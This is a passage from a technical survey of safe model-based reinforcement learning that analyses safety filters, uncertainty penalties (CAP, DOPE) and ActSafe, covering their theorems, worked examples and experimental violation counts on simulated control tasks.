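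No theorem guarantees that Dyna-SAuR's filter is safe. The method is meant to produce a policy that stays safe for a finite time with high probability, but nothing verifies that the trained network does this. Training stops when the average length of simulated runs stops improving. The flat boundary is exact only for systems in which the action affects the next state linearly. Safety in the model carries over to the real system only if the model is accurate throughout the certain set.

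Eisele and colleagues checked this accuracy on the cart in two slices of the state space, each a grid of $81 \times 81$ states with 32 actions per state. For each of the first five models of a run, every tested input in the certain set had a one-step error below 0.01. The certain set was also much smaller than the region where the model was accurate, so the threshold was conservative. This is direct evidence for the kind of assumption that UPSi's theorem makes, but it covers only single steps in one run of a four-dimensional system. They did not report the same check for the walker, where coverage is much harder.

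Dyna-SAuR gives up a proof but does most of its computation during training. Training one filter takes about 40 minutes for the cart and 7 hours for the walker. During driving, the system only evaluates a small network and projects the action onto one side of a boundary, which is a much smaller problem than computing UPSi's plan.

### Does a filter make the agent explore badly?

A filter removes dangerous actions but gives the agent no reason to choose informative ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021) raised an early form of this objection, criticising filters for being separate from policy learning. The policy may keep proposing full throttle towards the tyres because the filter always corrects it, so it fails to learn a good route and is unsafe if someone later removes the filter. In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for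 Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025), filters made even unsafe policies about as safe as their safe counterparts, but a method that included the constraint in policy optimisation was safe in every test and had a lower total task cost than the filtered policies.

One reply is that an ideal filter, which blocks only actions from which the agent cannot recover, leaves every safe policy available, including the best one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) pursues this idea and tests neural approximations of such a filter, with no safety violations for one approach. But these filters learned from a simulator. When the model is learned from scarce data, the filter must also block actions whose consequences are unknown, and the agent would learn the most from those actions. The argument for the ideal filter therefore does not show that UPSi or Dyna-SAuR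 leaves the best safe policy available.

UPSi matched unfiltered MBPO even on the drone, where the filter changed at least 81% of evaluation actions. Many of those changes may have been tiny, since the filter always picks the acceptable action closest to the proposed one. On the cart task, Dyna-SAuR started with data far from the goal and expanded the certain set until the cart could reach it. On the walker, however, the certain set grew less and the return stagnated. Eisele and colleagues conclude that their method is limited in how efficiently it can expand the certain set in high dimensions, and they suggest adding active exploration of the model.

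Another reply is to train the policy and the filter together. Agha, Kayalibay and colleagues (2025) do this with CASE, the algorithm in *Exploring Under Constraints with Model-Based Actor-Critic and Safety Filters*. The policy learns to respect the constraints through constrained optimisation, and a planning-based filter steps in when the policy would still break them. They report fewer violations during learning than with other recent constrained model-based methods, though CASE does not rule violations out. Dyna-SAuR has a simpler version of the same idea. It subtracts the distance between the proposed and the executed action from the policy's reward, which penalises the policy for proposing actions that the filter must change. It also trains the policy on the proposed action and the dynamics model on the executed action, so that the model learns what the system really did.

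Joint training addresses the criticism that the policy depends on the filter's corrections. It does less for exploration, and penalizing filtered actions could make exploration worse. The filter intervenes most near the edge of the certain set, so a policy that avoids intervention may also avoid the states where new data would enlarge the set. The cart's goal was close to the limits of the track, so its reward encouraged the policy to move outwards anyway. Where the reward doesn't encourage this, the agent needs a separate incentive to visit uncertain states. Wendl and colleagues, for example, combine a pessimistic switch to a prior policy with optimistic data collection.

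## Adding model uncertainty to the predicted cost: CAP and DOPE

A cost penalty applies while the agent is choosing a policy, whereas a filter corrects each action after the policy proposes it. The agent runs a policy only if its predicted cost plus the penalty for model uncertainty stays within the budget.

Two methods from 2021 gave the penalty its present form in safe model-based learning. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) introduced CAP, which adjusts the size of the penalty while the agent learns. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) introduced an algorithm of the same name for problems with finitely many states. ActSafe (As and colleagues) and SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) later developed the idea. Earlier work had also penalised uncertainty, and Ma and colleagues list examples from 2017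 onwards. They adapted their analysis from work on learning from fixed datasets and added a safety argument that does not depend on the type of cost or the type of dynamics model.

### One plan, scored twice

Suppose a collision costs 1, the budget is $d = 0.1$, and the agent is considering a three-step plan that drives the race car between two tyres. Let the uncertainty at each step be $u = 1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of times the agent has observed that situation, and the penalty be $\kappa u$ with $\kappa = 0.5$.

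| Step | Observations $m$ | Predicted cost | Penalty | Penalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approach | 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2. Gap | 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 3. Exit | 625 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The plan would pass on its mean prediction of 0.05, which is within the budget, but it fails on its penalised score of 0.13, mostly because the agent has little data about the gap. With four times as many observations of each step, the penalties would halve and the plan would pass with a score of 0.09. But the agent has to collect those observations by running other plans, because it may not run this one yet.

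### Why the penalised budget protects the real system

CAP discounts future costs by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Let $P^*$ be the true transition probabilities and $\hat{P}$ the learned ones. Suppose that $u(x,a)$ is at least as large as the total variation distance between them, which is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. Let $\beta = C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ be the largest cost that could still follow from any state. CAP then requires the second inequality below, and the first always holds:

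$$J_c(\pi, P^*) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat{P}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(c(x_t,a_t) + \gamma\beta\, u(x_t,a_t)\big)\right] \;\le\; d.$$

The first inequality follows from replacing the dynamics one step at a time, as in the return-gap inequality. At each step the model assigns at most a share $u$ of the probability to the wrong next states, and being in a wrong state changes the remaining cost by at most $\beta$. Any policy that meets the penalised budget in simulation therefore meets the ordinary budget on the real system. The converse does not hold, so CAP may reject safe policies.

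With finitely many states, the agent can compute a valid $u$ by counting. Let $S$ and $A$ be the numbers of states and actions, $N$ the number of episodes, and $m(x,a)$ the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $x$. Ma and colleagues prove that with

$$u(x,a) = \sqrt{\frac{S}{8\,m(x,a)} \ln\frac{4NSA}{\delta}},$$

every policy that solves the penalised problem during training is safe, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The guarantee does not cover the random policy that CAP uses to collect its first data.

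### Why the theoretical penalty is too large

The theorem guarantees that any solution is safe, but there may be no solution. Ma and colleagues tested CAP on an 8 × 8 gridworld with four actions, 30 rounds of training, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a budget equivalent to an average cost of 0.1 per step. For $\delta = 0.05$ and costs of at most 1, the formula gives a penalty $\gamma\beta u$ of about $1{,}020/\sqrt{m}$ per step. To bring this below 0.1, the agent would need more than 100 million observations of each state-action pair that its policy uses, but the whole experiment collected 15,000 observations.

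This bound multiplies several worst-case factors. The factor $\beta$ covers the case where every modelling error leads to the maximum cost from then on, although most errors in a gridworld put the agent one square from its predicted position. The factor $S$ covers errors in the probability of reaching every state, although a single move can reach only a few squares.

CAP therefore replaces the theoretical multiple by an adjustable number $\kappa$, and uses $\kappa/\sqrt{m}$ as the penalty in the gridworld. After each round it compares the real cost $\hat{J}_c$ with the budget and updates

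$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \kappa + \alpha(\hat{J}_c - d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. If the real cost exceeded the budget, the penalty grows, and if there was room to spare, it shrinks. In the gridworld, the first value comes from a search that starts high and halves $\kappa$ until the planning problem has a solution. This search finds a penalty the agent can work with, but nothing in it checks that the penalty is large enough for safety.

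The update removes the guarantee, because $\kappa$ rises only after the real system has exceeded its budget. Every run below the budget lowers $\kappa$ and pushes the policy towards the limit, so unless the model becomes accurate first, the penalty keeps falling until some policy exceeds the budget. In the larger experiments, $\hat{J}_c$ comes from a single episode, so the penalty can also fall when an unsafe policy happens to stay below the budget in that episode.

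### What CAP achieved

Ma and colleagues ran the gridworld experiment on 100 random layouts. Without a penalty, an average of 10.2 of the 30 policies exceeded the budget, even though the average cost across all 30 was below it. A fixed $\kappa$ of 0.1 reduced this to 0.7 but also lowered the return. CAP had no violations, and its return was nearly as high as without a penalty. However, Ma and colleagues write in the appendix that CAP's first policies had a higher average return than the best safe policy, possibly because they broke the constraint. This is hard to reconcile with a count of zero violations, unless the count excludes the first round or the measured returns were noisy.

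The larger experiments had no finite list of states to count. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state coordinates, the agent had to keep its speed below a limit. In Car-Racing, it saw only images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each step on which a wheel skidded had a cost of 1, and the budget was zero. CAP planned by sampling sequences of actions. Among those whose predicted cost plus the uncertainty penalty stayed within the budget, it kept the ones with the highest reward. If there were too few of these, it kept the sequences with the lowest cost, so it always returned a plan, even when no sampled sequence met the budget.

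The table compares CAP to fixed penalties and to two methods that learn without a dynamics model, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps.

| | Real steps | Final return | Final cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HalfCheetah (limit 152)** | | | | |
| CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 of 100 |
| No penalty | 100,000 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 of 100 |
| Fixed $\kappa = 1$ | 100,000 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 of 100 |
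| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 of 1,000 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 203 of 1,000 |
| **Car-Racing (limit 0)** | | | | |
| CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 of 200 |
| No penalty | 200,000 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 of 200 |
| Fixed $\kappa = 1$ | 200,000 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 of 200 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 of 1,000 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 of 1,000 |

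In HalfCheetah, CAP learned about as good a policy as PPO-Lagrangian with a tenth of the data and far fewer violations. After the same 100,000 steps, both model-free methods had no violations, but only because they had not yet learned to run. A fixed $\kappa$ of 1 was safer than CAP but earned a quarter less reward. Someone who knew in advance that 1 was a good value for HalfCheetah could have avoided the violations, but with the same value in Car-Racing, the car barely drove.

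CAP was much less safe in Car-Racing, where it skidded in nearly half of its episodes. With a budget of zero, the update rule can never lower $\kappa$, because the real cost is never below zero, and it raises $\kappa$ only after a skid. PPO-Lagrangian learned to stand still, so it stopped skidding.

In HalfCheetah, CAP trained a probabilistic ensemble of five networks and used the largest of their noise estimates as $u$, which does not measure epistemic uncertainty. The networks could disagree strongly in an unfamiliar state and still all predict little noise, so the penalty would be small where the model is least reliable. In Car-Racing, CAP used the disagreement between networks, which is closer to what the theorem requires. The HalfCheetah result therefore shows that a penalty tuned by feedback can work well, but it is weak evidence for the argument about model error.

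### DOPE: an optimistic model with a pessimistic cost

DOPE keeps the guarantee that CAP gives up in practice, while choosing its model *optimistically*. It works with episodes of $T$ steps, finitely many states and actions, and costs between 0 and 1. The agent uses its counts to estimate the probability of each next state and puts an error bar around each estimate. The plausible models $\mathcal{P}_n$ are all transition probabilities that fit within these error bars. Like the method of Curi and colleagues, DOPE encourages exploration by choosing the policy and the most rewarding plausible model together, but the chosen model may make a dangerous policy look safe.

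The penalty compensates for this. Suppose an action leads either to a clear track or to a crash with a cost of 1, and the data put the probability of a crash at 0.05, plus or minus 0.03. The optimistic planner may use 0.02 when the true probability is 0.08. Let $b_n(x,a)$ be the sum of the error bars over all possible next states, here $0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06$. Adding this to the optimistic prediction gives $0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08$, the highest expected cost within the error bars.

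The same reasoning works for whole episodes. The true probabilities and the chosen ones each lie within one error bar of the estimate, so they differ by at most two error bars for each next state. Probability removed from one state must reappear at another, so the total amount moved is half the sum of these differences, or at most $b_n$. Since the remaining cost is at most $T$, every model $P'$ in $\mathcal{P}_n$ satisfies

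$$J_c(\pi, P^*) \le J_c(\pi, P') + T\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} b_n(x_t, a_t)\right].$$

DOPE therefore adds $T b_n$ to the estimated cost of each step. It also adds an error bar for the cost, because it has to learn the cost too. If a policy meets the budget under this penalised cost in the chosen model, it meets the ordinary budget in the real system, however optimistic the model was.

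The published proof accounts for a difference of only one error bar between the two models. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, restate the penalty with a factor of $2T$, but $T$ is enough, by the argument about moving probability. They also point out that Bura and colleagues' penalty can grow from one episode to the next, which breaks a later step of the proof. They fix this with a slightly larger error bar that depends only on the counts.

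### The baseline policy and the regret

In the first episodes, the penalties are so large that no policy meets the budget once they are added. DOPE therefore needs a baseline policy whose expected cost $d_b$ is known and strictly below $d$. It runs this policy for a number of episodes that grows like $S^2AT^4/(d-d_b)^2$, up to logarithmic factors. After that, the baseline meets the budget even with the penalties added, and so does a mixture that sometimes follows the optimal policy. The agent can then start collecting data about states the baseline rarely visits.

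A penalty alone would still discourage such visits, so DOPE adds an exploration bonus to the reward. For errors in the transition probabilities, this bonus is $T/(d-d_b)$ times the size of the penalty. The bonus affects which policy the agent prefers among those that satisfy the penalised budget.

The main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-5\delta$, every policy DOPE runs in $N$ episodes is safe and the regret is at most

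$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{S\,T^3}{d-d_b}\sqrt{AN}\right).$$

Regret is the total reward the agent loses compared with running the best safe policy from the start, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. A baseline that uses most of the budget makes the bound worse, because it leaves little room to explore.

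The bound also leaves out very large terms that do not grow with $N$, such as $S^4T^9A/(d-d_b)^2$. In the smallest test problem, with three states, two actions and six steps, this term is about 280 million before logarithms, which is more reward than the agent could lose in 47 million episodes. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how fast DOPE learns in practice.

The experiments are more encouraging. Besides the three-state problem, Bura and colleagues simulated a wireless station that must keep a media buffer from running empty while using its fast service for at most half of the ten steps on average. Over 20 runs, DOPE never exceeded the expected-cost budget in either problem, while OptCMDP, which has no pessimism, often did. OptPess-LP, an earlier algorithm from *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) that combines a penalised constraint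 with a reward bonus, was also safe but kept running the baseline policy for much longer. Bura and colleagues used the error bars from the theory, so the algorithm they ran is close to the one they analysed. However, they computed the baseline from the true dynamics, which an engineer would not have.

Yu and colleagues reduced the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$ with a variant called DOPE+. In the penalty, they replaced the worst-case remaining cost with a bound on how much the remaining cost varies. This changes the penalty's main coefficient from $2T$ to $8\sqrt{T}$ and adds further terms. The new coefficient is smaller only for episodes of more than 16 steps. In a three-state problem with 30 steps, DOPE and DOPE+ both stayed safe for 200,000 episodes, and DOPE+ had lower regret.

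### Why DOPE does not extend to continuous states

DOPE's error bars shrink when the agent returns to the same state and repeats the same action. A real car almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed, so the count for each state and action would stay at zero or one and the penalties would never fall. Dividing the state space into cells would produce useful counts, but the next cell would depend on the car's exact position and speed within the current cell, which a table of transition probabilities between cells cannot represent.

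The planning step is a further obstacle. DOPE finds its policy and model by solving a linear program with one variable for every combination of time step, state, action and next state. The media problem has 21 states and needs 8,820 variables. A car problem with nine actions, 100 time steps and four state coordinates divided into ten cells each would need 90 billion. The regret bound requires an exact solution, and the safety proof requires at least a policy that meets the penalised budget. Training a neural network by trial and error in the model doesn't guarantee either one.

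*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) removed the dependence on the number of states by assuming that the transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features. An observation in one state then also reduces the uncertainty in others with similar features. The algorithm is safe in every episode, and its computation time depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. The theory still assumes finitely many states and actions, and somebody has to supply features in which the dynamics are exactly linear. A Gaussian process doesn't need these features and works in continuous spaces, so the penalty can use its error bar $\sigma_n$ in place of counts. The agent still needs a way to find a good policy without enumerating the states.

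## ActSafe: worst-case safety in the theorem, a cost penalty in the code

ActSafe (ICLR 2025) works with continuous states and actions, where an agent cannot count its visits to each state. As and colleagues present it as the first model-based algorithm for such problems with a proof of safety and a bound on the number of episodes it needs. The proof covers an idealised algorithm that judges every policy under the worst plausible model. The two programs they tested instead use estimates that take less computation, and in the program that learns from images the estimate is a cost penalty much like CAP's.

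### LAMBDA, the forerunner

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) introduced LAMBDA, which learns a dynamics model from camera images. The model compresses each image into a short internal state and predicts how that state changes. LAMBDA samples several such models from an approximate probability distribution over the network's weights and simulates the policy in each. It then uses the highest estimated cost for the safety constraint and the highest estimated reward for the objective. If five models predict costs of 12, 18, 15, 31 and 20 and the budget is 25, LAMBDA uses 31 and rejects the policy, even though the average of 19.2 is within the budget.

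LAMBDA was tested on six tasks from Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals or move objects without touching hazards. It was the only method compared that met the cost budget on all six tasks at the end of training, although it failed to learn one task that required pushing a box. LAMBDA trained for one or two million steps per task, while the model-free methods trained for 10 million, or 100 million for a four-legged robot.

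LAMBDA exceeded its budget while learning, which its designers named as an open problem. In the experiments of *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, it took about 1.5 million steps to meet the budget. That paper's algorithm, CERL, kept the worst-of-several estimate but used a more cautious optimiser, and it stayed safe throughout those experiments. Unlike LAMBDA and CERL, ActSafe deliberately collects data to find out which further policies are safe.

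### Why chasing reward can stall

Suppose the cost budget is $d = 0.1$ and the race car can choose between three policies. For each policy, the table gives the highest reward and the highest cost that any plausible model predicts, with the cost shown before and after the car has collected data close to the tyres.

| Policy | Highest plausible reward | Worst-case cost now | Worst-case cost with data near the tyres |
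|---|---|---|---|
| Wide arc | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Slow pass close to the tyres | 7 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Fast pass close to the tyres | 15 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The fast pass is the best policy and is within budget, but the agent cannot know this yet. Of the two policies it may run, the wide arc has the higher reward, so an agent that maximises reward drives the wide arc in every episode. It collects no data near the tyres, so the worst-case cost of the fast pass stays at 0.30.

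Optimism about reward does not help here, because the agent already scores the slow pass at its highest plausible reward of 7, which is still less than 10. As and colleagues make the same point about Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible model at random and follows the best policy for it. The agent needs a reason to drive the slow pass despite its lower reward, because the data from it would show that the fast pass is safe too.

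An agent that only seeks reward can avoid stalling if the most rewarding safe policy already passes through uncertain states, where it collects the useful data, but this isn't guaranteed.

### The safe set and the two phases

ActSafe keeps a safe set $\mathcal{S}_n$, which contains the policies it may run after $n$ episodes. It starts from a set $\mathcal{S}_0$ of policies that someone already knows to be safe. To enlarge the set, it uses the models $\mathcal{M}_n$ that have been plausible after every episode so far, so a model that earlier data excluded stays excluded. The pessimistic cost of a policy is its highest expected cost under any of these models:

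$$P_n(\pi) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\pi, f).$$

A new policy $\pi$ enters the safe set if it is similar enough to a policy $\pi'$ that is already there:

$$\mathcal{S}_n = \mathcal{S}_{n-1} \cup \{\pi : P_n(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d \ \text{ for some } \pi' \in \mathcal{S}_{n-1}\}.$$

The distance $D$ is an upper bound on how much more $\pi$ can cost than $\pi'$. With $\Delta_t = \|\pi(x_t) - \pi'(x_t)\|$ for the difference between their actions at step $t$, it is

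$$D(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \min\{L_c \Delta_t,\, 2C_{\max}\} + T C_{\max} \min\left\{\frac{L_f \Delta_t}{\sigma_w},\, 1\right\}\right].$$

The constants $L_c$ and $L_f$ limit how fast the cost and the next state can change with the action. The first term accounts for the immediate cost of the different action. The second accounts for the rest of the episode, as in the return-gap inequality, because a different action leads the car to a different next state.

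These steps are tiny. If an episode has 100 steps with costs of at most 1, and the pessimistic cost of a policy $\pi'$ is 0.05 below the budget, the second term alone requires that the new actions move the next state by at most five millionths of the noise's standard deviation, on average. The agent also cannot compute $D$ exactly, because the expectation is taken under the true dynamics. As and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is generally hard to evaluate in continuous spaces.

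Learning has two phases. In the expansion phase, ActSafe ignores the task's reward and runs the policy in the safe set that could encounter the most epistemic uncertainty:

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}_n}\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_{n-1}(x_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_{n-1}$ combines the error bars of all state coordinates, as before. The data shrink the error bars, the pessimistic costs fall, and new policies enter the safe set. After $n^*$ episodes the agent stops exploring for its own sake and maximises the task's reward within the set.

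Vignola and colleagues call this an explore-then-commit strategy. Wendl and colleagues object that the agent has to learn a policy unrelated to its task, which wastes computation and data. They also point out that theory can bound only the simple regret of such a strategy, which is the reward that the *final* policy loses compared with the best one. During the expansion phase, the agent may earn arbitrarily little. DOPE's regret bound covers the reward lost in every episode, so it rules out such poor performance in the long run.

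### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, a known norm bound $B$, dynamics and costs that change at a limited rate, and a nonempty set $\mathcal{S}_0$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that ActSafe runs is then within budget:

$$J_c(\pi_n, f^*) \le d \quad \text{for all } n \ge 0.$$

The proof of this part is by induction. If the model is calibrated, the worst-case cost $P_n(\pi')$ is at least the true cost of $\pi'$. The true cost of $\pi$ exceeds that of $\pi'$ by at most $D(\pi,\pi')$. Every policy $\pi$ that enters the set has $P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi')$ within budget, so the whole set is safe. This holds whichever policy in the set the agent runs, so searching for information cannot make the agent unsafe.

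The theorem also states that, for all $n \ge n^*$, the final policy $\hat{\pi}_n$ is nearly optimal:

$$\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{R}_H^{\epsilon}(\mathcal{S}_0)} J_r(\pi, f^*) - J_r(\hat{\pi}_n, f^*) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\hat{\pi}_n$ is the policy in $\mathcal{S}_n$ with the highest *worst-case* reward. The reachable set $\mathcal{R}_H^{\epsilon}(\mathcal{S}_0)$ contains the policies an agent could add in $H$ rounds of expansion if it knew the true costs and always kept them at least $\epsilon$ below the budget.

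The best safe policy may lie outside the reachable set. Suppose the known safe policy passes a tyre on the left, the best one passes it on the right, and every route in between hits the tyre. No chain of small safe changes leads from one to the other, so the theorem guarantees only a good route on the left.

### How many episodes the theorem needs

The theorem defines $n^*$ as the smallest whole number that satisfies

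$$\frac{n^*}{\gamma_{n^*}\,\beta_{n^*}^4} \;\ge\; \frac{(H+1)\,T^6\,C^4}{\epsilon^2} \cdot \frac{d_x \sigma_0^2}{\ln(1 + \sigma_0^2/\sigma_w^2)}, \qquad C = \frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\max\{C_{\max}, R_{\max}, \sigma_0\}}{\sigma_w}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step and $\sigma_0$ is the model's standard deviation before any data. The printed theorem omits the division by $\sigma_w$ in $C$, but the proof uses it.

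The quantity $\gamma$ is the maximum information gain, the same limit on what data can reveal that appears in the formula for $\beta_n$. For $N$ observations it is

$$\gamma_N = \max_{|G| \le N} \tfrac{1}{2} \ln\det\left(I + \sigma_w^{-2} \mathbf{K}_G\right),$$

where $G$ is a set of inputs and $\mathbf{K}_G$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of them. In the condition on $n^*$, the subscript counts episodes instead of single observations.

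The determinant is large when the inputs are nearly unrelated. With $k(z,z) = 1$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.01$, one observation has an information gain of 2.3. A hundred observations at nearly the same input have a gain of only 4.6, because each one mostly repeats the others. If the kernel treats the hundred inputs as unrelated, the gain is 231. A smooth kernel in few dimensions allows few unrelated inputs, so $\gamma_N$ soon grows slowly, and data from some states can be used to predict what happens in others.

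The multiplier $\beta_n$ grows roughly like the square root of the information gain $\gamma_n$, so the left-hand side of the condition behaves like $n^*/\gamma_{n^*}^3$. If $\gamma_n^3$ grew as fast as the number of episodes, this ratio might never become large enough, and the expansion phase might never end. Vignola and colleagues explicitly assume slow enough growth for their own bound, and state that common kernels such as the linear and squared exponential satisfy this assumption.

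Halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ multiplies the right-hand side by four, and doubling the horizon $T$ multiplies it by 64. The sixth power of $T$ comes from the proof, which bounds the uncertainty a safe policy can still encounter in one episode, after $n$ episodes of exploration, by a multiple of $T^2/\sqrt{n}$. Converting this uncertainty into an error in predicted cost adds another factor of $T$. The error must be at most $\epsilon$, and solving $T^3/\sqrt{n} \le \epsilon$ for $n$ gives $n \ge T^6/\epsilon^2$.

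The theorem requires far more episodes than any experiment could run. With 100 steps, four state coordinates, costs and rewards of at most 1, $\sigma_0 = 1$, $\sigma_w = 0.1$, a tolerance of $\epsilon = 5$ and a single round of expansion, it would require about $2 \times 10^{21}$ episodes, even if the information gain were still only 10 and $\beta$ only 7.5. As and colleagues explored for ten episodes in their GP experiments. The safety guarantee holds from the first episode and does not depend on $n^*$, but the near-optimality guarantee does not apply to runs of realistic length.

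### A simpler safe set

For the programs, As and colleagues drop the rule about similar policies and certify each policy directly:

$$\widehat{\mathcal{S}}_n = \{\pi : \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d\}.$$

This is the worst-case constraint, and it is still safe whenever the model is calibrated. It can even help the agent, since a policy no longer needs a similar neighbour that is already safe. If the model is accurate enough on the far side of the tyre, the car may switch from passing on the left to passing on the right. (As and colleagues state that the new set is always contained in the old one, which this case contradicts, but safety does not depend on that claim.)

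The change breaks the proof of near-optimality, which relies on a safe set that never shrinks. A policy can drop out of $\widehat{\mathcal{S}}_n$ when new data increase $\beta_n$ more than they reduce the error bars along its path. The new set may also be empty at the start, because a policy from $\mathcal{S}_0$ is safe under the true dynamics but could still exceed the budget under another plausible model.

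### The GP version: the worst of several random trajectories

The agent still cannot compute the maximum over $\mathcal{F}_n$. In the GP version, the planner proposes a sequence of actions and runs several simulations of it, called particles. At every step, it draws each particle's next state from a Gaussian with the GP's mean and standard deviation. It then uses the highest cost among the particles in place of the worst-case cost.

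This estimate can be far too low. Suppose the GP's standard deviation for the car's sideways position is 0.1 at each of 25 steps, and that errors add up. With $\beta_n = 7.5$, under some plausible model the car drifts 0.75 to the right at every step and ends up 18.75 off course. A particle gets a new random error at each step, so errors to the left and right partly cancel. Its final position has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the rightmost of ten particles is on average about 0.8 off course.

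The GP may still be calibrated in this version, but the next step of the safety proof fails because the estimated cost can now be lower than the true cost. The code also treats the budget as a soft limit. It subtracts a large multiple of any excess cost from the planner's objective, so the planner can still return an unsafe plan if it finds none that scores higher.

However, the particles spread out where the GP has little data, so a plan close to the limit is more likely to have at least one particle that crosses it. This makes the planner more careful than one that uses only the mean prediction, and the experiments test this difference.

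### The image version: a penalty with a hand-set weight

For images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of the same kind of dynamics model as LAMBDA. At each simulated step, the program picks the next state at random from the networks' predictions and uses the disagreement between them as $\sigma_n$. The pessimistic cost is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(c(x_t, a_t) + \lambda \|\sigma_n(x_t, a_t)\|\big)\right],$$

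where $\gamma$ here is a discount factor, not the information gain. As and colleagues note that a suitable $\lambda$ makes this a true upper bound on the cost, but they tune $\lambda$ by hand.

As with CAP, a weight taken from the theory would be too large to use. In Safety Gym, an episode has 1,000 steps and a budget of 25. With costs of at most 1, noise of 0.1 and $\beta_n = 7.5$, the return-gap inequality gives a weight of 75,000. An average error bar of less than a millionth per step would then use up the whole budget.

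This version loses more of the safety proof than the GP version does:

- **Calibration.** Nothing guarantees that the true dynamics lie within the ensemble's error bars. The networks also learn their own internal state, so there is no fixed function $f^*$ on that state to which a norm bound could apply.
- **The upper bound on cost.** If $\lambda$ is too small, the penalised cost can be lower than the true cost.
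- **The safe start.** The agent begins with untrained networks and no known safe policy, so it first collects data without a safety constraint.
- **The restriction to certified policies.** Training improves the policy in small steps, and the optimiser guarantees that each step stays within the penalised budget only under conditions that the program does not meet.

The optimiser is the one that CERL used, log-barrier stochastic gradient descent (LBSGD). Writing $\tilde{J}_c$ for the penalised cost, it maximises

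$$J_r(\pi) + \eta \ln\big(d - \tilde{J}_c(\pi)\big),$$

which falls without limit as the cost approaches the budget. The pressure to reduce cost is proportional to $\eta/(d - \tilde{J}_c)$. With $\eta = 1$ and a budget of 25, it is 0.2 at a cost of 20 and 10 at a cost of 24.9. LBSGD also shortens its steps near the limit. Its guarantee requires unbiased estimates of the objective, the constraint and their gradients, and As and colleagues say that they cannot formally ensure this.

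### Safety in the experiments

The GP experiments used two simulated tasks. On the pendulum, the cost was how far the angular speed exceeded 6, with a budget of zero. On the cart-pole, the cost was how far the cart went beyond 0.5 from the centre, with a budget of 0.75 per episode. After ten episodes of exploration, the program used the learned model to plan how to swing the pole up.

As and colleagues compared ActSafe with a variant that plans with only the mean prediction and with OPAX, which seeks out uncertainty in the same way but has no safety constraint. ActSafe incurred no cost during exploration, while both alternatives were unsafe. On the pendulum, OPAX and ActSafe both covered the state space well, but only OPAX exceeded the speed limit. The comparison with the mean-only variant is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the particles, and it shows that even a crude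 allowance for uncertainty can prevent violations in small systems. It doesn't test the theorem, though, and no policy could strictly meet the pendulum's budget of zero under the theorem's Gaussian noise.

The image experiments used three Safety Gym tasks, in which a simple robot had to go to a goal, press buttons or push a box. Each run had 5 million steps, and the first 200,000 were a warm-up in which the agent was free to exceed the budget. ActSafe was compared with LAMBDA, the model-free method CPO, and BSRP-Lag, another method that plans with a learned model. All of them had the same warm-up. Over 10 random seeds, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the others on all three tasks. It also stayed within budget on a four-legged robot.

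The warm-up takes 200 full episodes, which is 4% of the data. An engineer would need a padded test area, a supervisor or existing driving data for it. As and colleagues also tried a simulator as a substitute for the warm-up. The agent trained for 300,000 steps in one version of a task and then continued in another with different motors or floor friction. ActSafe stayed safe after the switch, but versions without the penalty or without LBSGD did not always stay safe.

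ActSafe exceeded the budget during learning when As and colleagues replaced LBSGD with LAMBDA's optimiser, even after the warm-up and with the same penalty. The safety of the image version therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the penalty. LBSGD stays some distance from the limit, which also leaves some room for errors in the penalised cost.

### Does the expansion phase help?

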